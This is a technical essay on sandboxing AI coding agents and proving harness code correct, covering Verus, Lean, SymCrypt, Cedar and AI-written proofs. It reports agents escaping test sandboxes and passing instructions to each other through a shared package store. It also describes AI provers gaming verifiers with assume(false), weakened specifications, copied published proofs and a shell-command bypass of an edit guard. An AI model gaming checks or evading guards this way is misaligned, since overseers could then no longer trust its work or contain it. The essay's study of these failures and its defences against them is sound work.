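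The same race can affect any supervisor that inspects system calls. After a supervisor tells the kernel to continue a call, the kernel reads the call's arguments from the program's memory again, and another thread may have changed them. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this for network connections by copying the address once, checking the copy and making the connection itself. It also looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, and keeps the result, so nobody can later redirect an approved name to a different machine. It leaves file paths to Landlock, whose rules don't depend on text that a program can alter.

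An open file descriptor is a permission, much like a `Pass`. Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, so a file that was already open stays usable. A harness that has opened a secret file has to close it before starting a sandboxed command, or the command may inherit the descriptor.

### How much of a sandbox has anyone proved?

The measures so far rely on the kernel or on a virtual machine, which runs a guest operating system on simulated hardware, so a bug in either could let the agent escape. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports that a tester at the security firm Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking, because the virtual machine has too much code the agent can attack. NVIDIA's red team still recommends a separate kernel for the sandbox because it adds another barrier.

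Proofs are most advanced for small components. Early work focused on WebAssembly, or Wasm, a compact instruction format in which a program can access only its own block of memory and the functions its host provides. That guarantee depends on the compiler inserting the right bounds checks. In 2022 Jay Bosamiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built two compilers that address this weakness in different ways. vWasm comes with a machine-checked proof in F* that the machine code it produces stays within its own memory. rWasm translates the program into safe Rust, so the Rust compiler enforces the bounds. The resulting code runs about as fast as code from ordinary Wasm compilers, but its safety depends on the Rust compiler being correct. Neither guarantee covers what a host function does when the program asks it to open a file.

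WaVe (2023) is a Rust runtime that supplies the file and network functions Wasm programs use. Its developers used Prusti to prove that no call breaks the program's memory isolation or reaches files and connections that the host hasn't granted. `read_file` needs this same property, and WaVe's proof establishes it for a whole set of system functions in executable Rust code. The proof assumes that the operating system follows the specification of each system call. Willison has been running an agent's Python code inside Wasm, but with the ordinary runtime wasmtime, which has no such proof.

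The kernel of Tock, a Rust operating system for microcontrollers, keeps applications apart partly through the chip's memory-protection hardware. Researchers verifying this isolation with Flux found several subtle bugs, some of which let a malicious application take over the whole system. Rust's ownership rules did not prevent these bugs because the mistakes were in how the kernel configured the hardware. The repaired version, TickTock (2025), has a simpler design, and Flux checks its isolation proofs in about half a minute. The proofs cover every board Tock supports in one ARM family, and three RISC-V boards. Xu and colleagues list what must be trusted for Tock's isolation to hold, including the compiler, the linker and any device that can write to memory directly. Relying on a Flux proof also means trusting Flux and Z3.

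Atmosphere, also from 2025, is a new microkernel, which means it keeps only the most basic kernel functions and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It has roughly 6,000 lines of executable Rust, and Verus proves that this code refines a simpler abstract kernel. The team wrote the code and proof together, so there was no older version to find bugs in. Xu and colleagues summarise the guarantee as functional correctness, memory safety and freedom from leaks. The guarantee does not cover Verus, Z3, the compiler, some low-level system code, the assumptions about Rust's core library, or devices beyond the kernel's protection.

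AWS uses this approach in its data centres. Its Nitro Isolation Engine, which Nucleus cites as a precedent, is a Rust component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on servers with the Graviton5 processor. AWS used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove this separation, but the proof does not cover what an agent does through a connection that its own machine is allowed to use.

The verification of Firecracker is more modest. Firecracker is AWS's lightweight virtual-machine monitor, written in Rust, which Nucleus uses for its strictest mode. In 2023 AWS engineers used Kani on the parts that handle requests from the guest, including the code that limits how much data a guest may transfer. Kani found a rounding error there that let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. The error is harmless in itself, but testing seldom finds faults of this kind. The Kani harnesses leave out most of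 Firecracker and all of KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs the guest.

Size explains much of this pattern. Xu and colleagues counted the lines of code linked into several Rust kernels, including Rust's core libraries. Tock has under 5,000 lines, Asterinas about 20,500 and Theseus about 49,000. Linux has tens of millions of lines of C, far more than the system that Anderson rejected as too large.

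Agents mostly run on the large systems. According to Willison's summary of Anthropic's products, Claude Code runs under Seatbelt on macOS, and on Linux it runs under Bubblewrap, which relies on the Linux kernel. Claude.ai uses gVisor, a replacement kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and Cowork uses a full virtual machine. There appears to be no published proof of isolation for any of them. Someone who wanted a verified sandbox for an agent today could combine a small kernel with a Wasm runtime such as WaVe, but would have to give up most of the software that makes a coding agent useful.

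### Sandboxes that share a channel

Real sandboxes have failed. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet during internal tests and hacked outside companies' servers, though Willison notes that Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake.

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. It recommends a scale that scores how a restriction is enforced. A rule that the program can ignore gets 1 out of 4, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly, as with Landlock, gets 3. The scale helps spot proxy settings that a program may bypass, which are not mediation.

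*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes a problem that stronger sandboxes don't solve. In test runs at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes discovered that they could leave instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks readers to imagine the same situation with personal agents that belong to different people and communicate through email, Slack or shared documents. A message could then take over one agent, which would pass it to the next. Green writes that these conditions are "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

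The argument is strong where it concerns proofs, because each sandbox theorem in this section covers only one sandbox. Two sandboxes can each satisfy their theorems while text passes between them through a channel that both policies permit. This doesn't violate complete mediation, because each message passed a check that allowed it. Franco and Gershenson make a similar point about groups of agents. A proof covering this case would have to treat the shared store as part of the system and include a rule about what one agent's writing may cause another to do.

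The evidence for the worm itself is weaker. The agents that left each other instructions ran inside one company's infrastructure, where they shared a task and probably a model. Green says that OpenAI has shown self-replicating prompt injections to be possible, but that nobody has yet seen one in the wild. Personal agents differ in their models, tools and permissions, which may or may not slow the spread of such a message.

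Mediation can still limit the damage if the checks consider where text came from. Under the label rules in Tether or Nucleus, a message that another agent could have written enters the context as untrusted, and the policy can require approval before the recipient sends anything onward. That would stop the chain at the first forwarding step. However, an office agent would then need approval before sending anything after reading almost any email, and people who approve nearly every prompt are a weak safeguard. An owner can avoid many of those prompts by splitting the work as Sandlock does, so that the step that reads mail cannot send any.

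In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the AI safety community has mostly read the year's incidents as failures of alignment, meaning failures to train models to have the right goals. They look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity one. OpenAI describes a similar division in Codex, where the sandbox limits what commands can reach and training guides how the model uses what it can reach. The altered formatting package is a problem for training, because no rule about files and addresses could distinguish it from an ordinary edit to the project.

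## Does the proof cover the code that runs?

Cedar's theorems are about a Lean model, but AWS runs a Rust engine. A bug in that engine would leave every theorem true, so only testing can find it. Atmosphere's theorems are about the Rust code that is compiled into its kernel, so Verus should reject a bug in that code.

There are three ways to tie a proof to a running program. In direct verification, a tool checks the same Rust source that the compiler uses. In translation, a tool converts that source into a proof assistant's language, and people or AI prove theorems about the result. With a separate model, people write a second, simpler version of the program, prove theorems about it, and test whether the running program behaves the same way.

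| Link | Examples | After a change to the running code | Remaining weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | Atmosphere (Verus), WaVe (Prusti), TickTock (Flux), parts of Firecracker up to a bound (Kani) | The verifier checks the new code | Errors in the verifier, false contracts on unverified functions |
| Translation | SymCrypt (Aeneas) | The tools translate it again and recheck the proofs | Errors in the translator, wrong models of libraries and processor instructions |
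| Separate model | Cedar (Lean), SoundGate (Verus and TLA+), Hazmat (TLA+) | The proofs still pass | Any difference that the tests miss |

Using a translator doesn't guarantee the second kind of link. Nucleus used Aeneas to translate its character filter, but the Rust it translated was a mirror of the production function. Similarly, Aeneas couldn't translate the generic code of `fold_matrix`, a function in Plonky3, so Klaus and colleagues wrote and verified `fold_step`, which works only on 64-bit numbers.

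PocketFlow, Agenra and LEANGUARD run code compiled from the verified programs, so they have no separate model of the decision logic. But those programs are written in Dafny or Lean instead of Rust, and unverified code surrounds them.

### SymCrypt

Ho and colleagues verified SymCrypt's Rust largely as its engineers wrote it. The theorems state that each function returns what the published cryptographic standard requires. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, preview builds of Windows already use the verified SHA-3 and ML-KEM code. When an engineer changes the Rust, the team can regenerate the Lean version and replay the proofs. If a proof breaks, either it needs updating or the change introduced a bug.

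Verifying the code itself can expose errors that a simpler model would leave out. An experimental implementation of another algorithm, FrodoKEM, had a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers. It should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It first combines all the differences into one number, `diff`, which is 0 only if the lists match. The last line was:

```rust
((diff as u32).wrapping_sub(1) >> 8) as u8   // should be >> 16
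```

If `diff` is 0, subtracting 1 wraps around to the largest 32-bit number, and the result is correctly 255. If `diff` is 1, the result is correctly 0. But if `diff` is 257, the subtraction gives 256, and shifting that right by 8 bits gives 1 instead of 0. A shift of 16 bits always gives 0 for unequal lists, because `diff - 1` is then below 2¹⁶. A test with lists that differ only in their last bit would pass despite the bug. The bug could make the algorithm return a value that depends on a secret after a check had failed. A separate model would probably just compare the lists for equality, so it would not contain the bug.

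The proofs also exposed a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code, which could return a few wrong bytes when a program collected the output in several calls. SymCrypt's engineers found the same bug independently by differential testing, so a proof wasn't the only way to catch it.

Even in SymCrypt, the verified code differs from the running code in a few places. SymCrypt gets much of its speed from special processor instructions that Aeneas can't analyze. For verification, the team replaces them with stand-in functions that are not in any production build. Of these, 122 are ordinary Rust functions, mostly transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals, and 11 are axioms. The team tested the modelled operations against the real instructions. SymCrypt therefore still depends on differential testing, but for small operations that rarely change instead of a whole engine.

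Whether the theorems apply also depends on how the library is built and called. Rust can compile different code for different processors, so Charon runs the compiler once for each target and merges the results. The proofs cover only 64-bit x86 and 64-bit ARM builds. Much of SymCrypt is still in C, and Lean doesn't check whether a C caller meets a theorem's preconditions.

The team took about six months to verify its first piece of ML-KEM, the fast polynomial transform. Adding a whole algorithm now takes about a week of work by an AI agent and a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, Cedar's 4,877-line evaluator and authorizer would cost about $15,000 to verify. That assumes policy code is as easy to verify as cryptographic code, which nobody has shown.

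### Hazmat and the limits of a design proof

Hazmat (August 2026) specifies its containment design in TLA+, but the program users install is separate Go code. A checker can find mistakes in the design that are hard to see in code, such as an order of events in which a restriction disappears too early.

However, results about the design don't cover mistakes in the Go code. Suppose the design requires every file to be inside the project folder, and a programmer implements this with the prefix comparison that accepted `/workshop`. The design is still correct and the model checker finds no errors, but the agent reads the wrong folder. The same would happen if a later update removed the check.

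SoundGate's proofs are also about models, but Khan tested the deployed Rust against one of those models. Anyone assessing a tool with a verified design should check whether the developers have tested the deployed code this way and whether they repeat the test after each change.

### What zero disagreements can show

Suppose a product and its model disagree on a fraction p of the inputs that a random generator produces. One test misses the difference with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n clean tests, we set this probability to 5%:

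```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. If p were larger than 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. After a million clean tests, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3 in a million. The bounds for Cedar and SoundGate come from the same formula.

This bound holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same generator, and neither program changes. It covers only inputs the generator can produce, so more tests from that generator would not have exposed Cedar's faulty `in` operation.

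An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a policy engine gives the wrong answer for exactly one 64-bit order number, and the generator picks order numbers uniformly. Then:

```
p = 1/2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰
```

At 100 million tests a night, the generator would need about 500 million years on average to hit that number. The test report would be accurate, since p is far below 3 in 100 million. But p is only the probability that a generated input triggers the fault. An attacker who finds the fault by reading the source code can send that order number on the first attempt, and the attack succeeds every time.

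A better generator narrows this gap by favouring unusual values, such as zero or the largest possible number, but its author has to guess where the faults are. Checking every input in a limited range covers an attacker who stays within it. Khan's exhaustive comparison does this for two runs with two keys, and Kani does it up to its bound.

### The specification and the assumed functions

Even when a tool verifies the running Rust directly, the guarantee depends on a trusted base, starting with the specification. Cryptographers have an advantage because public standards define what their code should compute, whereas no such standard defines what an agent may do in a particular company. SymCrypt's core specifications, for example, take 2,421 lines of Lean, and the standards they formalize take 25,729 lines of text. Reviewers can compare the two, and the team also ran the specifications on official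 test values.

A specification can also leave out behaviour that matters. SymCrypt's theorems cover what its functions return but not how long they take, and timing can reveal a secret key. The team separately tests the compiled programs for such leaks. A harness that compares secret access tokens could leak them through timing even if its access decisions are provably correct.

The proof also depends on functions whose contracts the verifier assumes without checking. For `read_file`, these include `is_work` and `open_beneath`. SymCrypt has a function that erases secrets from memory using raw pointers, so the team wrote an axiom stating that it sets every element to zero. If the function left some elements unchanged, the theorems that rely on the axiom would still pass.

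### The verifier and the solver

A verifier can accept a wrong program because its rules are wrong or because its own code has a bug. Hance and colleagues addressed the first problem with VerusBelt, a machine-checked proof about the types Verus uses for pointers, shared data and threads. Using an idealised version of Rust in the proof assistant Rocq, they defined what it means to own or borrow a value of each type. They then proved that the typing rules respect those definitions, so code accepted under the rules is memory-safe and meets its specification. An earlier proof by Verus's developers covered a much smaller subset, without threads.

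VerusBelt also shows how to extend Verus to mutable references in general. Like Creusot, it describes a mutable reference by its current and final values. Without restrictions, this approach leads to a contradiction. Suppose proof-only code could read the final value, f, and then store f + 1 as the last update. Then f would equal f + 1, and from that the verifier could prove anything. VerusBelt avoids this by restricting how proofs can use values that depend on the future.

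VerusBelt's theorem is about an idealised version of Verus, not the tool that programmers run, much as the Lean model is an idealised version of Cedar's Rust engine. The tool's translation of Rust into formulas could have a bug even if all of Verus's rules are sound. VerusBelt also leaves out Verus's assumed contracts for common library types such as `Vec` and `HashMap`, and it simplifies Rust's rules for pointers.

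The main dispute about hax is over its translation of Rust. *hax*, by Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues, describes a tool for verifying security-critical Rust, including code for authentication and authorization. The tool supports several provers because each is better at some kinds of proof, but users then have to trust the translation to whichever one they choose. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined the 35-phase translation to F* and reported three classes of difference in meaning between the original Rust and its translation, including one in which a translation step can distort behaviour that matters for security.

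Suppose a translator turned the 32-bit addition in `charge` into addition without an upper limit. A prover could then show, with no precondition, that the new total is always at least as large as the old one. The proof would be valid for the translated function, but the property would fail in a compiled program that wraps on overflow, where adding 3 billion to 3 billion gives about 1.7 billion.

Kobeissi's firm has been in a public dispute with Cryspen, which maintains hax. Symbolic Software (2026) says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, then published a response about the strengths and limits of formal verification. This is one side's account, but Klaus and colleagues cite the firm's technical findings to explain why they use hax cautiously.

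Many of the reported failures are unrelated to translation. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code that the proofs never covered. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) later raised the count to sixteen, with causes that also included wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. Users of a partly verified library therefore need to know which functions the proofs cover.

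Verus also relies on a solver, Z3. Ordinary Lean proofs don't need a solver, but SymCrypt's proofs also use two tactics, `native_decide` and `bv_decide`, that run compiled code to prove some claims. Ho and colleagues list both tactics as trusted.

### The compiler and the standard library

Verus relies on the Rust compiler to enforce the ownership rules, and so does the private `Pass` token that guards `open_and_read`. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found several dozen type-safety issues in the compiler. In one case, the compiler could accept a program written entirely in safe Rust that reads memory after releasing it. The maintainers were working on a fix when Anthropic published the findings in December.

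The danger is greatest when an attacker can supply Rust code that the harness compiles and runs in its own process. For example, an agent that writes a plug-in might use such a flaw to forge a `Pass`. If the harness's developers write all its code, an attacker would first have to find a place where that code already triggers the flaw, and no reports so far show that this is common.

The standard library is a more immediate concern, because almost every Rust program calls it. Much of it contains unsafe code behind functions that safe programs can call. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* counts more than 74 reported soundness bugs in three years. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes others that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find in `core` and `std`, the library's two main parts. Some of these bugs let code written entirely in safe Rust trigger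 undefined behaviour, meaning the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does.

Bae traces the bugs to three mistaken assumptions in unsafe code. The first is that a function it calls won't panic. For example, library code might move an item out of a list, call the programmer's function and only then update the list's length. If that function panics, the clean-up code may release the same item twice. The second is that something the programmer supplied, such as a comparison function or a reported length, is correct. The third is that the operating system behaves as expected.

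The findings don't invalidate the proof of `allowed`, which uses only list access and string comparison from the library, but they show that the assumed contracts for library functions can be false. Verus assumes contracts for `Vec` and `HashMap`, and Aeneas uses hand-written models or axioms for library functions it can't translate. If a call corrupts memory even in rare cases, a contract that specifies a normal result for every call is wrong, and so is any guarantee that depends on it.

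Verification can close part of this gap. A function proven never to panic can't trigger a bug of the first kind, and a comparison function proven consistent can't trigger one of the second. Neither proof helps when the library's assumptions about the operating system are wrong. Bugs in unverified code matter too, because all code in a process shares memory. A memory error in the harness's logging code could overwrite the list of parts that `allowed` is reading. Running the check in its own small process, as SoundGate does, reduces the amount of code that can cause this.

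*Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that detects undefined behaviour while a program runs. The tool has found dozens of real bugs, and the standard library's automated tests already use it. Miri can find only errors that occur during the runs it observes, so the Kani harnesses that cover every input up to a bound are a useful complement.

### The operating system and the hardware

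The contract for `open_beneath` assumes that the kernel refuses any path that leads out of the folder, and the same kernel enforces every Landlock rule. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws in Linux that let a program gain extra privileges. The agents took about 30 hours to find and reproduce candidate flaws, and the whole project cost about $1.21 million. Linux maintainers had already fixed 61 of the flaws. A sandbox may block access to some of the others, but a program that exploits one may be able to escape the kernel's restrictions.

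On Linux, safe Rust code can also break Rust's guarantees without any bug, by opening the special file `/proc/self/mem` and writing to its own process's memory. A file-writing tool with no path check would let an agent change the harness while it runs, including the code of a verified permission check. Confining writes to `/work` also prevents this, if the kernel enforces the rule on the opened file.

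The processor and its firmware sit beneath the kernel. SymCrypt's stand-in functions follow the manufacturers' manuals, so its proofs assume that the chips do too, and testing on real hardware checks this only for the values tried. Firmware can also have flaws. Help Net Security describes one in Caliptra, a security component built into chips to check that a machine starts only approved firmware. The flaw could have allowed Caliptra to run unverified firmware, and its developers had fixed it before Anthropic published its report.

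## Who checks the specification when AI writes the proofs?

AI agents wrote most of SymCrypt's proofs, and nobody had to read them, because Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a mistake in it. Ho and colleagues still had to review the theorems, because the kernel checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem states the intended property.

### How well AI proves Rust code

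*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 functions and lemmas from eight open-source systems verified with Verus, including Atmosphere. For each one, an AI agent gets the specification and has to write the proof. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, the best agent completed just over 80% of the tasks. In the updated results, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94%. The model probably wasn't reproducing proofs from its training data, since it completed 93% of the Atmosphere tasks, and Atmosphere's code wasn't public before the model's training ended.

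Most of these tasks normally include the statements of lemmas that engineers wrote for the original proofs. Removing these statements cut Opus 4.5's success rate from 92% to 87% on the 460 tasks that had them. On the hardest project, a controller for clusters of machines, the model proved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas.

*SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by turning each main theorem or function into a series of tasks, each keeping less of the original proof than the last. With no supporting lemmas, GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of 60 targets on a budget of $5 per attempt. The eight it failed had the longest series, at least 86 tasks each. Because long series contain most of the tasks, the model reliably solved only 35% of tasks overall.

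Results for Rust translated into Lean are similarly mixed. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, restated 1,007 competition problems in Lean. The best model had originally produced a valid Verus proof for 13.95% of them on its first attempt. With the Lean versions, every current frontier model proved nearly all of a ten-theorem sample. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a harder test from small Rust programs translated by Aeneas. Their system, which runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5, proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of full contracts.

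### What this does to the cost

Proving a check like `allowed` takes one invariant and two hints, which is well within these agents' abilities. Proving that a whole harness refines an abstract model is closer to the long proofs that GPT-6 Sol failed.

Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per VeruSAGE task on average, so a tool with 100 functions of that difficulty would cost about $1,400 to verify. Without lemmas, the average was $52. Newer models are cheaper. In tests by Silva and colleagues, 463 attempts by GPT-6 Luna cost $162, about 35 cents each, and Luna did nearly as well as Sol. For comparison, *Pre-QED* (2026) puts the original verification of the seL4 kernel at about twenty person-years.

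Verification is recurring work, because proofs break when the code or the verifier changes. In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to write 1,387 lines of Verus proof for the memory-management module of Asterinas, a Rust kernel, and the kernel's developers accepted the proofs. Over six months, the team had to adapt the module's verification code to new versions of Verus eight times. In some cases the specification was wrong, and a person had to repair it before a proof was possible.

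*Pre-QED* concludes that the bottleneck has moved from working out how to prove something to deciding what to prove. The proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so an agent can keep trying until one passes, but a proof of a wrong specification may pass at once. A theorem that a program never crashes is useful and easy to state, but it would hold even for the prefix check that let Claude Code reach files outside its folder.

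### Three specifications that pass the wrong program

The correct contract for `allowed` was `ok == inside_work(parts@)`. Here is a contract that every possible program satisfies:

```rust
fn allowed(parts: &Vec<Part>) -> (ok: bool)
    ensures
        inside_work(parts@) ==> (ok ==> inside_work(parts@)),
{
    true
}
```

The specification applies only when the path is already inside `/work`, and then its conclusion is true whatever the function returns. Verus therefore accepts a function body that allows `/etc/passwd`, even though the specification seems to require that the function accept only paths inside `/work`.

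A contract can also have real content and forbid too little:

```rust
spec fn starts_in_work(p: Seq<Part>) -> bool {
    p.len() >= 2 && match p[0] {
        Part::Name(n) => n@ == "work"@,
        Part::Up => false,
    }
}
```

With `ok == starts_in_work(parts@)` as the postcondition, Verus rejects a function that always returns true and one that accepts `/workshop/x`. But it accepts the earlier "tempting repair", which lets the agent read `/work/../etc/passwd`.

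The third contract keeps the correct postcondition and assumes the hard part:

```rust
fn allowed(parts: &Vec<Part>) -> (ok: bool)
    requires
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < parts@.len() ==> parts@[i] is Name,
    ensures
        ok == inside_work(parts@),
```

The precondition says that the path contains no `..`. Comparing the first name is then correct, and a short induction proves it. Verus will now reject `one_round`, which calls `allowed` on a path from the model, because nothing shows that the path has no `..`. An agent told to make the project verify can remove that error by adding a promise to the unverified function that calls the model:

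```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn ask_model(context: &String) -> (action: Action)
    ensures
        action matches Action::ReadFile(p) ==>
            forall|i: int| 0 <= i < p@.len() ==> p@[i] is Name,
```

Everything verifies again, and the postcondition of `allowed` is as strong as before, but the proof now assumes that no attacker will get the model to write `..`.

### Can AI write the specification?

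*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 581 programming-contest problems in plain English and asked for Verus preconditions and postconditions. In May 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right. Other frontier models got between 51.1% and 57.8%, often failing on problems they could write correct code for. The incorrect specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

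The team found these errors by compiling each specification into ordinary Rust and running it on examples. The examples included inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's solutions, and these exposed faults that the contests' official tests did not catch. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the examples caught.

The same method works on `read_file`, and three examples are enough to expose the three bad contracts:

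| Example | What a correct contract does | Contract it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| `/etc/passwd`, answer "yes" | rejects the answer | the one every program satisfies |
| `/work/../etc/passwd`, answer "yes" | rejects the answer | `starts_in_work` |
| `/work/drafts/../notes.txt` as an input | accepts the input | the one that assumes no `..` |

A tool's owner can also judge examples more easily than formulas, but examples expose only the mistakes somebody thought to cover. None of these three would reveal the false promise on `ask_model`, which is in a different contract.

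### Passing without a proof

An agent can also cheat on purpose to get a passing verdict. Philipp cites an earlier system whose model learned to write `assume(false)`, and another in which 12% of candidate proofs were unsafe. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes models that earned full reward from the Dafny verifier without writing the intended algorithm. Some specifications were too weak, and in other tasks the model called a leaked helper function that already computed the answer.

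*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) reports a related case, also in Dafny. One agent wrote a formal rule for who may join a clinical trial, and a second was supposed to work out the rule independently and write code for it. The second agent's code instead called the first agent's rule, so the proof that they agreed was trivial. This happened once in the study. It can't happen in this form in ordinary Verus code, because executable code cannot call a specification function.

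Silva and colleagues found that in 11 attempts GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original project and pasted in the published proofs. The proofs were valid, so copying them would do no harm in a real product, but it made the benchmark useless. The team discarded the results and cut off internet access.

| Shortcut | What it would look like for `allowed` | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the statement | Swap in the contract that every program satisfies | Freeze the specification before the agent starts work |
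| Assume the result | Write `assume(false)` in the body | Search for assumptions and reject any not on an approved list |
| Mark the code as trusted | Put `external_body` on `allowed` | The same search |
| Promise something about unverified code | Add the postcondition to `ask_model` | Freeze the contracts of unverified functions too |
| Change the program | Delete a feature that is hard to prove | Require the executable code to stay identical |
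| Write a test that can't fail | Assert `true` | Run the test on deliberately broken code |

Silva and colleagues' checker requires executable code to match the original byte for byte and every contract to stay the same. It also searches for assumptions in any helper functions the agent adds. For Lean, Ganguly and colleagues freeze the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, accept only listed axioms, and have a separate agent write each statement before the prover receives it.

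### Attacking the defences

Philipp designed a system on the assumption that its AI agents would cheat. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, and the agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, do the rest. The system produces programs that check solver answers. For each type of answer, the agents wrote a specification in Isabelle and then a fast checker in Rust, verified directly with Verus.

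Nobody can inspect an "unsat" answer, so a modified Z3 writes out its reasoning and these checkers confirm each step. They certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to Z3 for 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves, in about the time Verus took to verify the packages. The other packages were Philipp's own examples, so the result doesn't show how much of other people's code the method would cover.

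After a specification is reviewed, a program blocks the agents from editing it. A manifest lists every assumption and trusted function, and another program fails the build if the code contains an unlisted one. A separate agent repeats all the checks from a clean copy, because an agent's report on its own work isn't accepted as evidence.

Philipp then planted defects of the kind a cheating agent might introduce and counted how many got through:

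| Planted defect | Number | Got through at first | Got through after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a solver's answer | 5 | 0 | |
| Tampering with the translation to the solver | 39 | 0 | |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption or trusted function | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can't fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Trusted output code that prints the wrong verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

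All the defects that got through targeted the ordinary, unverified scripts that enforce the rules. The edit blocker monitored the editing tools but not shell commands, so `sed -i` could rewrite a frozen specification. The search for trusted functions read one line at a time and missed a marker split across two lines. The zeros in the last column show only that the fixes stop these particular defects.

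Deliberately changing verified code also tested the proofs. Verus rejected 396 of 492 small random changes that still compiled. Many of the rest were harmless, but all six handmade changes to the printing of the final verdict in Philipp's system passed at first, because the proofs covered the decision but not the line that printed it. An access check has the same weakness if it decides correctly but the code around it misreads the answer.

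The guards run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could alter them. A sandbox would be the natural fix. One agent trying to delete a leftover branch had already tried a low-level command that the guard didn't cover, but the harness's own permission system stopped it. Philipp also knows of three bugs in the version of Verus used that let ordinary code prove something false without leaving a suspicious marker that a search could find. Finally, a specification that requires only that a claim be true if the checker accepts it would allow a checker with a hidden trigger that makes it reject valid input, and no automatic gate would catch this.

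### Hiding the code from the specification writer

If a model reads a program and then describes what the program should do, it may describe what the program already does, including its mistakes. Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this when they verified PocketFlow, whose proofs are in Dafny. In their pipeline, the step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the code. A later step builds the formal model from the code but can't change the property. This keeps the code out of the prompt for the first step, but the model might have seen it in training because PocketFlow is public.

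Each specification then has to pass three gates:

1. It must parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
2. The proof must fail when the pipeline strips its invariant down to basic well-formedness and empties its lemmas. If such a gutted proof still passes, the specification demands almost nothing.
3. The proof must fail when a language model inserts a plausible modelling error.

If a gate fails, a repair step may edit the proof but not the property.

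Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on both of their PocketFlow workflows, each with and without the barrier. The barrier made little difference for the file-reading workflow. For the document-retrieval workflow, the template had no field suited to retrieval. With the barrier, the model used an existing field to represent retrieval and proved a real property about it. Without the barrier, the model identified the mismatch and left that field unwritten. The rule about the field then held because the field was always empty, and the rule passed all three gates.

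In the `read_file` example, the equivalent is the rule "every path in the log of reads lies inside `/work`" in a harness that never writes to the log. The gates work by damaging the proof's invariant, so they missed the empty rule, which didn't depend on the damaged part. Moon and Varshney suggest also requiring that the field be non-empty in some reachable state. For `read_file`, that means showing one run in which the log contains a path.

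The outcome favours hiding the code, although four runs are little evidence. The gates also check only whether a property has content, not whether it forbids enough. PocketFlow's rule about reading passed all three gates, even though it may have the same prefix flaw as Claude Code's old check.

### Rules drafted from company documents

For many agent tools, the specification starts as a handbook or a system prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that systems that turn such text into formal rules typically rely on a single, unvalidated call to a language model. The text also leaves terms such as "sensitive data" and "trusted sites" undefined.

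Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) add checks to this step in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Their program builds a Cedar schema from the tools' definitions, and a language model drafts Cedar policies to fit it. Cedar's own tools then check the policies for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, rules that have no effect, and conflicts between rules. A second language model judges whether the policies match the original text, and the first model revises them.

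Mondl and colleagues tested the method on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Researchers had earlier written guardrails by hand for 23 of the rules, and the generated policies covered more of the 88. In replays of recorded runs, with the hand-written guardrails already in place, the policies would have blocked all 32 manipulated runs that tried to change a record, but also 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to.

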